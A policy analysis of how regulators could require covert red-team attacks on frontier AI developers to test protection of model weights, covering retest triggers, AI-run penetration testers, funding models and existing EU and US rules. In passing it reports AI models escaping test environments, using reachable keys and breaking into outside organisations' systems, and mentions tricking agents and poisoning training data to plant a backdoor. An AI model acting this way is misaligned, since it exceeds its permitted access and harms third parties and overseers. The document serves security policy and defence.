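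A sensible way to choose an interval between one and three years would be to run the first two full tests about a year apart and count the new attack paths that the second one finds. If it finds few, and the developer has repaired the old ones promptly, the authority could extend the interval to two or three years. If it finds many, the interval should stay at one year. The interval should also shrink if the developer is changing faster every year. *Inspection Policies* gives an example of a machine that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. Its first check is due after about 206 units of time, but its tenth is due only about 53 units after the ninth.

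### What should trigger a retest?

The rules for payment cards and US government cloud services call for extra testing after a "significant change". A frontier developer changes something significant every week, so it would need a more specific list of the changes that trigger testing. The list below is a proposal, not a summary of rules in force.

| Trigger | Deadline for the retest | What the red team tries |
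|---|---|---|
| The developer plans to put its best model's weights at a new site or hosting company | Before the weights arrive | Getting a dummy file out of the new site |
| The developer replaces its login system, its limits on outgoing data or the software that assigns work to different clouds | Within 30 days | Reaching the weight store from an ordinary employee's account |
| An AI agent gains access to the weight store, or the number of people who can copy the weights grows by a quarter | Within 30 days | Misusing the new access, or tricking the agent into doing so |
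| An outsider gets into a restricted system | Within 30 days of removing the intruder | Following the intruder's route and obvious variations on it |
| The developer repairs a serious weakness | Within two weeks of the repair | Repeating the attack and looking for a way around the repair |
| A new model would be far more useful to an attacker than earlier ones | Full test starts within six months | All scenarios, with a more capable attacker in mind |

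Under this list, Anthropic would have needed a retest before putting the weights of its best models on SpaceX's computers, but not before launching Claude Fable 5.2, unless that model was much more dangerous than its predecessors. That seems about right, because moving to a new host changes much more than releasing a new model does.

The retest after a fix is the cheapest item and perhaps the most useful. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta say in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that organisations should check that their fixes don't introduce new problems. A developer might also block the password that the red team used but leave the same account open to an internal program. A tester who knows the original route could find this in a day or two.

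A developer could evade a threshold, for example by giving people access to the weight store a few at a time so that no single increase reached a quarter. The authority could prevent this by adding up changes over the previous twelve months and requiring the developer to keep a log of them for inspection. It could also order one retest a year on a system it chose, which would give the developer a reason to keep the whole network secure.

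The list would still miss some dangerous changes. If the developer outsourced its help desk, as the bank did in the earlier example, none of these triggers would apply, although the new staff might be easier to fool. If the list included every such change, the developer would always be retesting, so the full test has to cover these cases.

### Can AI run the tests?

AI agents already make some kinds of testing much cheaper. Lin and colleagues compared their ten professionals with ARTEMIS, a system in which one AI model plans the attack, others carry out parts of it in parallel, and a final step checks the findings. They put the cost of a professional at $60 an hour. One version of ARTEMIS, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, cost $18 an hour, and another, which combined models from several companies, cost $59.

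Both versions reported 11 flaws in the first ten hours. Of the cheaper version's reports, 55 per cent were valid, compared with 82 per cent of the more expensive version's. The more expensive version came second, behind one of the professionals, on a score that rewarded serious and technically difficult findings. Only two of the professionals' 71 reports were false.

The agents sometimes made basic mistakes. ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that 80 per cent of the professionals found, because exploiting it required clicking through a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned when their browsers would not load the page.

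A more worrying weakness for threat-led testing was that ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on, whereas the best professionals used the flaws they found to get further into the network. An attack path is a series of such steps. When Lin and colleagues gave the agent hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, which suggests that it struggled more with spotting opportunities than with exploiting them.

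The hourly prices exclude supervision. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and paying the researcher $60 an hour would more than quadruple the cost of the cheaper version. But customers also pay more than a professional's wage. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) reports that testing companies typically charge $100 to $300 an hour. The paper's AI agent took over user accounts on a network for an average of $17.47 each.

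These trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better at the technical work. One long attack attempt a week with Fable 5.2 would cost roughly $42,000 to $208,000 a year, based on the earlier estimate of $800 to $4,000 per attempt. The number of real flaws such an attempt would miss is harder to estimate. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) found that benchmarks overestimated how well agents performed in real penetration tests. Newer benchmarks, including one that Irregular released in June 2026, test actions closer to those in a real attack, such as gaining extra privileges and reaching a restricted network.

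The best interval between tests shortens as they get cheaper. Suppose an AI-run test costs $10,000, including the engineers' time to check its reports, and can find half of the new attack paths. With the same $1 billion loss, the formula gives an interval of 16 days. Security companies already sell a similar service, called continuous automated red teaming, in which software probes the network continuously rather than once a year. A developer that ran such tests every two weeks would find a misconfigured server at a new host long before the next human red team arrived.

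The other half of the paths may be beyond an AI tester. Lin and colleagues barred phishing and other deception, and the university's IT staff knew about the trial and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the trial didn't test whether an agent can fool an employee or stay hidden from a blue team. AI can write a convincing email, so deception may be the first of these gaps to close. But software can't follow someone through a locked door, plant a device under a desk or notice that the night guard never checks badges. An insider test also needs a trusted employee to behave suspiciously so that testers can see whether colleagues report it.

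Using AI models as testers creates its own risks, especially near the developer's model weights. David Slater of the red-teaming company Armadin told Axios that models try to escape from their test environments and use whatever keys they can reach. A developer would have to confine such a tester strictly, which would make it a less realistic attacker.

The choice of model is also difficult. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, so Claude might miss weaknesses that it introduced when writing Anthropic's code. Using a competitor's model would reduce this problem, but it could mean sending the competitor details of the developer's defences. A capable model with published weights, running on the developer's own machines, may be the best compromise.

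Gekker and colleagues think near-continuous testing may prove more valuable than periodic tests, citing the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two inspectors full time at every operating reactor site. Two resident testers at $2,000 a day each would cost a developer about $0.9 million a year. They could try the doors at a new data centre in the week it opened and check repairs the day after engineers made them. But the blue team would soon recognise their habits, and after a year or two the testers might share the assumptions of the developer's own engineers. Rotating them would help, as would an occasional full test by outsiders that the blue team doesn't expect.

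## Who should pay for the tests?

Frontier developers should pay for their own threat-led tests, which they can easily afford. A public authority should collect the money and choose the red team, because a company that hires its own testers can pick lenient ones and keep them away from its weakest systems.

Other industries already use all four of the main ways to pay. Under CBEST and TIBER-EU, the tested firm hires and pays the red team. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges reactor owners for its inspections, and the European Commission charges the largest online platforms for supervising them under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content. CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, test some organisations for free. The US nuclear industry itself organises the force that carries out mock armed attacks on its plants.

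| Who pays | Precedent | Who chooses the testers | Who sees the report | Who can cut the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested company | CBEST, TIBER-EU | The company, within the authority's rules | The company and the authority | The company's board, down to the legal minimum |
| The industry, through fees to an authority | NRC fees, DSA fee | The authority | The authority and the company | Legislators |
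| Taxpayers | CISA and NSA red teams | The agency | The agency and the company | The government and Congress |
| The industry, through its own body | Nuclear industry's mock attackers | The industry body | The body, the company and any regulator involved | The member companies |

### Can developers afford it?

The illustrative red team for a test against a state attacker cost $3.4 million. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A yearly test would cost about 0.005 per cent of that revenue. For a company with revenue just above California's $500 million threshold, it would cost about 0.7 per cent.

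The $65 billion figure is uncertain because it comes from a single unnamed source and is annualised revenue (the "run rate"), which scales up a short recent period, often one month, to a full year. For a company growing this fast, the run rate can be far higher than revenue over the past twelve months. EconoTimes' figures of 5,300 employees and just over $6.6 million of revenue per employee imply about $35 billion, though they may cover a different period. A test would cost 0.01 per cent of that lower figure. If revenue were only a tenth of it, the share would be 0.1 per cent.

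Revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can afford if it has trained a dangerous model but not yet sold anything. If the training cost $200 million, roughly the reported cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, a yearly test would add 1.7 per cent to that cost, which is noticeable but wouldn't decide whether the project went ahead.

### When the company hires its examiner

Having the company pay has practical advantages. The tests need no public budget, and the control team knows which systems are fragile. In finance, the authority's supervision also limits the firm's freedom over the test.

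The firm still has a conflict of interest. It wants to find its weaknesses, but it also wants the authority to think well of its security. The testers want the firm to hire them again. These incentives can weaken the test even if nobody lies. The firm can accept the cheapest bid, and the testers can spend their last week documenting what they already found instead of trying an attack route that would embarrass the head of security.

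Two features of financial-sector tests weaken this conflict. The tests are not pass-or-fail, so the firm gains little from a clean report. Red teams also build their reputations by breaking in, whereas an accountant's clients usually hope to hear that everything is in order.

Both protections would be weaker for AI developers. If the authority allowed longer intervals after good results, as the previous section suggested, developers would have a financial incentive to get a clean report. Moving from yearly tests to one every three years would save a developer about $2.3 million a year in red team fees. A testing company with only five possible customers would also have good reason to avoid displeasing any of them.

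Organisations that test how AI models behave already depend on developers in this way. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, says that developers grant access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". He blames this dependence for short testing windows and limited access. His complaint is more about access than payment, so new funding wouldn't fix it unless testers also had a legal right to carry out the test.

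### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays an examiner comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants there. Under the existing rules, each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator.

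The researchers randomly moved about half of the plants to a new system. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff then repeated some of the auditor's measurements at the same plant (a "back-check"). In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives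 rather than from differences between auditors.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Presumably their owners expected the regulator to act once it had accurate reports. An AI test authority that didn't act on honest reports couldn't expect the same effect.

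Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody knows how much central payment would have achieved without the back-checks. This matters for security testing, where back-checks are harder. A second inspector can measure the same chimney a few days later, but a second red team may by bad luck miss a real attack path. The ten professionals who attacked the same university network mostly found different flaws.

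As a partial substitute, the authority could secretly plant a few harmless weaknesses, such as an account that opens only a dummy server, and see whether the red team reports them. It could also ask another tester to repeat the steps in the red team's report. These checks would catch a lazy or dishonest team, though they wouldn't show how many real attack paths an honest team had missed.

Random assignment also works less well when there are few testers. If three companies qualified and one of them already advised the developer on its defences, the authority would have only two left. The authority should still choose the tester, since it can at least rotate the companies.

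### Fees collected by an authority

US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. In recent years, owners have paid an annual fee of a little over $5 million for each operating power reactor. The NRC also charges just over $300 an hour, or about $2,500 a day, for work on a particular plant. The owner of a plant that needs more inspection therefore pays more, but can't replace an inspector who finds too many problems.

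Even with fee funding, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is subject to politics, because Congress approves its spending each year. Congress could cut the inspections even though taxpayers would save almost nothing.

The DSA fee depends less on yearly political decisions. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year and divides the total among the platforms and search engines it has designated as very large, mainly by number of users. EU budget rules reserve the money for this work. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the fees charged in 2025 at €54.8 million, which all the companies paid on time. The average was about €2.3 million for each of the 24 services designated at the end of that year.

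The companies also keep suing over the fees. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The reason was procedural, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission had set out its method for counting users in an annex to each company's decision, but the law required a delegated act, which is a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The judges found no error in the duty to pay. They left the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

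By the end of March 2026 both judgments were under appeal and nine other cases were pending. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) says companies object to how the Commission counts users and to its use of profits from the whole corporate group. The fees are small for companies of this size. Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

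An AI levy could avoid some of these disputes with a simpler formula. *TikTok Technology v Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2025) describes how the Commission relied on two outside data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, to estimate user numbers. A levy based on training compute would have a similar problem, because developers often don't disclose how much they use.

Profit would be an even worse basis for the fee. The DSA caps each company's fee at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta has complained that this makes profitable companies pay a disproportionate share. Several AI developers have lost billions while training models that a foreign state would want to steal, and under the same cap their profitable competitors would pay for their tests.

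The NRC's hourly charge is a better model. An authority could bill each developer for the tester-days its own test used, without estimating users, profits or compute. Billing this way would also encourage developers to keep their weights in fewer places, since each additional cloud company might add $200,000 to the bill.

Neither precedent guarantees that the authority would find good testers. The Commission expected to spend €58.2 million in 2025 on the tasks the fee covers but spent only €42.6 million. It had hired 80 people, but later than planned. It will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when estimating its 2027 costs. A new AI authority could just as easily collect money before it had the staff to spend it, though it could hire outside teams in the meantime. The Commission spent €3.5 million of its DSA money on nine contracts with outside experts.

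### Red teams supplied by the state

Government red teams can do things that commercial teams can't. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), another RAND report, points out that some use classified intelligence to imitate the methods of states such as China and Russia. Government teams can also spend longer on a test. CISA's attack on a federal agency took eight months, whereas commercial engagements typically last two or three.

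CISA offers its tests free to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, and the NSA can test defence contractors. Mitch and colleagues recommend extending the service to frontier developers. They expect some reluctance, because developers may worry about trade secrets, customer data and the risk that a government team's findings will lead to closer scrutiny. They suggest starting with purple teaming, in which the attackers work openly with the developer's defenders.

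The main obstacle is a shortage of testers. Mitch and colleagues describe chronic problems with recruiting and keeping red team staff, and high demand from the US military for the people available. If each test takes ten testers eight months, testing five developers every year would take 8,500 person-days, or the full-time work of about 39 people, and few government teams could spare that many.

A government can also shrink its red team suddenly, as the United States did in early 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* quotes Christopher Chenoweth, a penetration tester who worked on a CISA contract. He said DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had cut his entire red team and its support staff, more than 100 people, and then a second team. CISA denied laying off its red team. It said it had ended contracts to save money,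 its own employees had kept their jobs, and its red teams were working without interruption.

Both accounts could be accurate, because ending a contract removes contractors but not employees. However, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that CISA also lost red team employees who were still on probation. Mitch and colleagues agree that the number of red team personnel fell. Nobody has published before-and-after figures for the red teams that would show how much capacity CISA lost.

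CISA as a whole shrank from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would have removed nearly 900 more positions. But in June 2026 the homeland security secretary said he wanted to recruit about 600 people. The White House has since announced that CISA has added more than 200 staff and expects over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

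CISA still offers free tests. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two infrastructure organisations that had recently asked for one. Defenders at one organisation never noticed the attack, while those at the other caught the first intrusion. But CISA is planning a year-long review of its services, so a developer that relied on a free test in 2026 couldn't be sure of getting another in 2028.

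### A proposal for government-funded exercises

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that the US government pay for regular red team exercises at frontier developers. They are mainly concerned about tampering rather than theft. An attacker who corrupted the training data could, for example, make a model write insecure code whenever it recognised an American company's software.

One proposal would split each exercise in two because few people are good at both parts. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the developer's systems. Private companies that specialise in attacking AI models would then start with some access and try to corrupt a model on a separate test system, to avoid ruining a real training run. The first part closely resembles a threat-led test for weight theft, and one team could probably look for weaknesses that allow either theft or tampering.

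The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in the second year. The first two years might therefore cover three to five companies, which is most of the sector in the United States. By the third year, the programme could become mandatory for frontier developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure.

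Banerjee and Aarne cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA red team attacked US military networks and simulated attacks on critical infrastructure with publicly available tools. It exposed serious weaknesses and set off reforms that eventually led to US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. That success is encouraging, but the government was mostly testing its own networks and could order the repairs. To get a private developer to make repairs, it would need the developer's cooperation or a law.

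The government would classify the results and share only anonymised lessons with the other developers. Classification makes sense for a document that explains how to steal or corrupt a frontier model, but it could stop some of the developer's own engineers from reading about the flaws they have to fix. Mitch and colleagues note that US security clearances require citizenship, while AI research relies heavily on people born abroad. The agencies would have to write a second, unclassified version with enough detail for the engineers to make the repairs.

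### A pool run by the industry

The developers could also pay into a common fund to hire a red team. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which they already share information about threats, would be a natural host. The fund wouldn't need a new law, and it could give a permanent team steady work.

The nuclear industry shows the risk of letting an industry hire its own testers. In 2004 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired the security company Wackenhut to manage the force that plays the attackers in mock armed attacks. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants, so its attackers would often be testing its own guards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, questioned whether the force could be independent. The arrangement was tolerable only because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned the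 exercises and judged the results.

An AI pool without a regulator would lack that safeguard. If five companies split the budget equally, any one could threaten to withdraw its fifth after a harsh report. The members are also competitors, so none would want the others to read about its weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues rate industry-run certification medium-low for the security it would achieve, mainly because strict standards might drive members away. An industry pool could still help small developers buy ordinary tests, where less depends on the result.

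### The developer's risk or the nation's defence?

The case for charging developers is that they create the risk and profit from it. They decide how capable a model to train, where to store its weights and how many people can copy them. If taxpayers paid for the tests, they would bear part of the cost of a developer's decision to spread its weights over ten sites. It would also be hard to justify asking the public to cover a bill that amounts to 0.005 per cent of a company's revenue.

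The opposing argument is that defence against foreign states is a public task. Nobody expects a shipping company to fight off a navy. Only a government has the secret intelligence needed to describe what an operation by one of the most capable states (OC5) might look like. The public also gets much of the benefit, since a stolen model could harm people who have never done business with the developer.

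One compromise is to divide responsibility by type of attacker, as US nuclear rules do. Reactor owners must be able to defend their plants against a defined group of armed attackers, and they pay for that defence. Since the 1960s, however, the rules have not required them to protect against an attack by an enemy of the United States, which is the government's job. AI developers could similarly pay for tests against the attackers that a commercial red team can imitate, while the government pays for tests against the rest.

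The developer would then pay for its own staff time, any repairs and the commercial red team. An authority would choose the team and charge the developer fees to cover it. The government would contribute classified intelligence and, for the most demanding scenarios, a few specialists. It would need far fewer than 39 testers for this, and if Congress cut their jobs, the rest of the test could still go ahead.

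The exception is the first round of tests, which would take place before any law allows an authority to charge fees. The government should pay for this round because the results would help Congress decide whether to require the tests, and legislators should be wary of evidence from testers the developers hired. Testing two volunteer developers would cost about $6.8 million in red team fees.

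## What security testing do existing rules already require of AI developers?

None of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States requires a frontier developer to let a red team attack its live systems without warning. The closest rule is an EU code of practice whose signatories promise "frequent red-teaming" of their networks and buildings, but they can choose the testers, the dates and which attacker to simulate. From 2028 Illinois will require yearly independent audits of whether developers follow their published safety plans. These audits won't involve trying to steal the model weights.

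### Reading the access list or getting onto it

Suppose a developer promises that no more than 20 people can copy its model weights. In an audit of controls, an outsider asks for the access list, counts the names and checks that somebody reviews the list as often as the developer promised. In a threat-led test, the red team tries to gain enough access to copy the weights itself, perhaps by persuading the help desk to reset an engineer's password.

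An audit is usually cheaper than a threat-led test, covers every control the developer has promised and puts no live system at risk. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees Illinois's audits as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage AI risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. An auditor can establish this for some controls without attacking anything, but not for others. For example, an auditor can learn from records who opened a file, but not whether a guard would let a stranger into the building.

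Tests of a model's hacking ability have a different purpose: to find out how much harm the model could do to other people's networks. The US government is setting up a voluntary scheme for such tests. According to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*, an executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government can't block a release, and it has not disclosed its methods or the score at which a model would count as highly capable.

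A high score in such a test is a reason to guard the weights better, but it does not show how well the developer guards them now. A hacking test can still expose weak security by accident. CADE describes how an OpenAI research model, during a test, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations because of a badly configured test environment. A threat-led test mainly checks whether an intruder can get in, rather than whether a model can get out as it did in these cases. The two problems overlap, since an intruder already inside might be able to send stolen weights out by the same route.

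### The EU AI Act and its code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The article also requires adversarial testing of the model, but not of the company, so a developer can meet that requirement without a simulated attack on its network.

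A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out the details. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that following the code is optional and that providers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to protect each model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release until they publish its weights or securely delete them, even if they have retired the model. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it also means that some older models lose this protection as published models improve.

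Each signatory sets a "security goal" naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory expects. Since the wording doesn't explicitly include state attackers, a developer could argue that stopping criminals (OC3) is enough. That argument would be weak for a company with one of the world's best models, because signatories must consider their models' capabilities when setting the goal.

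An appendix lists the ways in which signatories check that they meet the goal:

- "frequent red-teaming as appropriate", to test network and physical access and look for gaps
- regular security reviews by independent outsiders, if the signatory's own expertise is inadequate
- bug bounties for systems that the public can reach
- periodic tests of employees' integrity.

Here red-teaming means simulating attacks on the company, as it does in banking. But the drafters didn't specify how often counts as "frequent" or set a minimum length for the tests. They also didn't require outside testers, scenarios based on threat intelligence, or keeping the test secret from the company's defenders (the blue team). A signatory could have two employees spend a fortnight on it and still claim to have done the red-teaming. A signatory can also replace red-teaming with another measure that achieves the same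 objective.

Before launching a model, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report describes the signatory's security goal, its defences and how they meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. The signatory must attach any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The required attachments don't include the findings of its own red team, so the AI Office may learn that employees attacked the weight store without learning how far they got. For its most capable models, the signatory updates the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

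The AI Office has had formal powers to investigate and enforce since 2 August 2026, though it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Later in August, the Commission sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission didn't name the companies and left out some developers with which it had already been in close dialogue.

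The chairs who led the chapter's drafting had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. The larger number of requests doesn't prove them wrong, since the questions also covered copyright, which concerns smaller providers too. The Commission could learn from such a request that a developer hadn't attacked its own defences for two years, but not whether a red team could get past them.

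### California, New York and Illinois

The US states rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's SB 315 start a year later. The three laws have almost identical definitions and duties, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The heaviest duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the shared requirements, which include publishing a safety framework, reporting on new models and telling the state about serious incidents.

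SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. Each developer chooses its own protections, so its framework could promise a red team attack every year or leave out testing altogether. But the law also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so they must carry out any testing they promise there.

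Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A separate California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. A certifier might have required a threat-led test. In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's law as the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement.

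The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports. This duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as one if that is later. One of those rules, worded much like California's, requires the developer to describe how it secures unreleased model weights. The Act doesn't define "unreleased", but the term presumably covers all weights that the public can't download, because otherwise the duty to describe their security would end when the developer launched the model.

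The auditor must have experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models, but it doesn't need anyone who can break into a network. It can see all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and forbid copies. These conditions suit a review of documents. The Act gives the auditor no right to test the developer's systems by attacking them, so a developer could refuse such a test and still pass the audit.

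State officials may see less than the AI Office does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still black out passages to protect its cybersecurity. A careful developer would black out any route an attacker could take to the model's weights, which makes sense in the public version but could leave the state unaware that the route exists. By contrast, a bank's test authority assesses the red team's findings itself.

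The state may not hear about an actual theft either. Under both the Illinois Act and SB 53, unauthorised copying of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a model only to study it, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. Without such a report, a state deciding how often a developer needs testing would lack one of the most useful facts, which is whether the developer's models have already been stolen.

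Illinois law makes it awkward for a developer to weaken a security promise. The developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that had promised yearly red team attacks could drop them, but customers and competitors would see the change. They couldn't sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Wilson Sonsini.

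### Developers' own tests and promises

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any state required them. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for regular independent testing by expert red teams as part of the security level meant to stop criminals. Google DeepMind's framework links dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework provides for outside auditors to check its security controls. In February 2026, however, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Where no law applies, a company could drop a promise of testing in the same way.

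The closest public example of a threat-led test comes from OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that SpecterOps, an outside security company, was carrying out continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's live corporate, cloud and production systems. But OpenAI published no findings with the announcement, and it didn't say how many people took part or whether they had tried to copy model weights. SpecterOps works for OpenAI, and no public authority approves the scope or confirms that the attacks were serious.

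OpenAI also says that outside companies regularly run penetration tests on its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Customers have good reason to ask for these tests, since their data passes through those products. The tests are less useful as evidence about the security of the model weights, which an intruder might reach through a supplier or an engineer's laptop without touching the products.

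The industry accepts red-teaming in principle. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that penetration testing and red-teaming are among the foundations of security for frontier AI. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He also argued that new AI capabilities don't call for new kinds of security practice, which supports borrowing a method that banks already use. He didn't say how often the members test themselves or against which attackers.

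Meserole also warned about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a better one. The tests described here would do little to prevent this, and a threat-led test aimed at the weights would miss it, because the competitor can collect the answers through the official service.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. On-site evaluators could notice within days that engineers had moved model weights to an untested site, while a yearly auditor might not find out for months. But like resident testers, they could hardly mount a surprise attack, and evaluators hired to study how models behave may have no experience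 of breaking into networks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

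The controls are mostly about what the models do. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from the conservative news site The Western Journal, quotes the companies' commitments to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to ensure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. None of the four commitments mentions theft of the weights, so an auditor could check them all without asking who can copy a model.

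The companies also have a lot of freedom in choosing the auditor and its methods, because the accord sets up no common auditor or single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who will audit the auditors, though she runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

The White House has since added deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, it said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month before that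 review, which is enough time to read policies and interview staff but much too little time for a threat-led test. The phrase "model safety" suggests that the auditors will concentrate on how models behave.

### Three ways to add a threat-led test

In the EU, the quickest route would be guidance from the AI Office. It could explain that, for the most capable models, "frequent red-teaming" means a covert attack by outsiders at least every year or two, with findings the office can read. The drafting chairs wanted the chapter reviewed regularly, for instance every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.

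The AI Office would need three or four full-time staff to supervise the tests if 15 developers were each tested every two years, and each test took fourteen months and two managers each working one day a week. The chairs had asked for 100 people in its safety unit. But guidance on a voluntary code can't force a company to accept an attack on its live systems, and a strict interpretation might persuade some signatories to leave the code.

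In the US states, a technical standard could have some of the same effect. Developers in California and Illinois must describe how they take account of national standards and industry best practices. If NIST, the US standards agency, published the specifications for elite red teaming that Gekker and colleagues want, developers would have to explain how they took account of them. Illinois's auditors could then check the explanation, though a developer might simply explain why it preferred something else.

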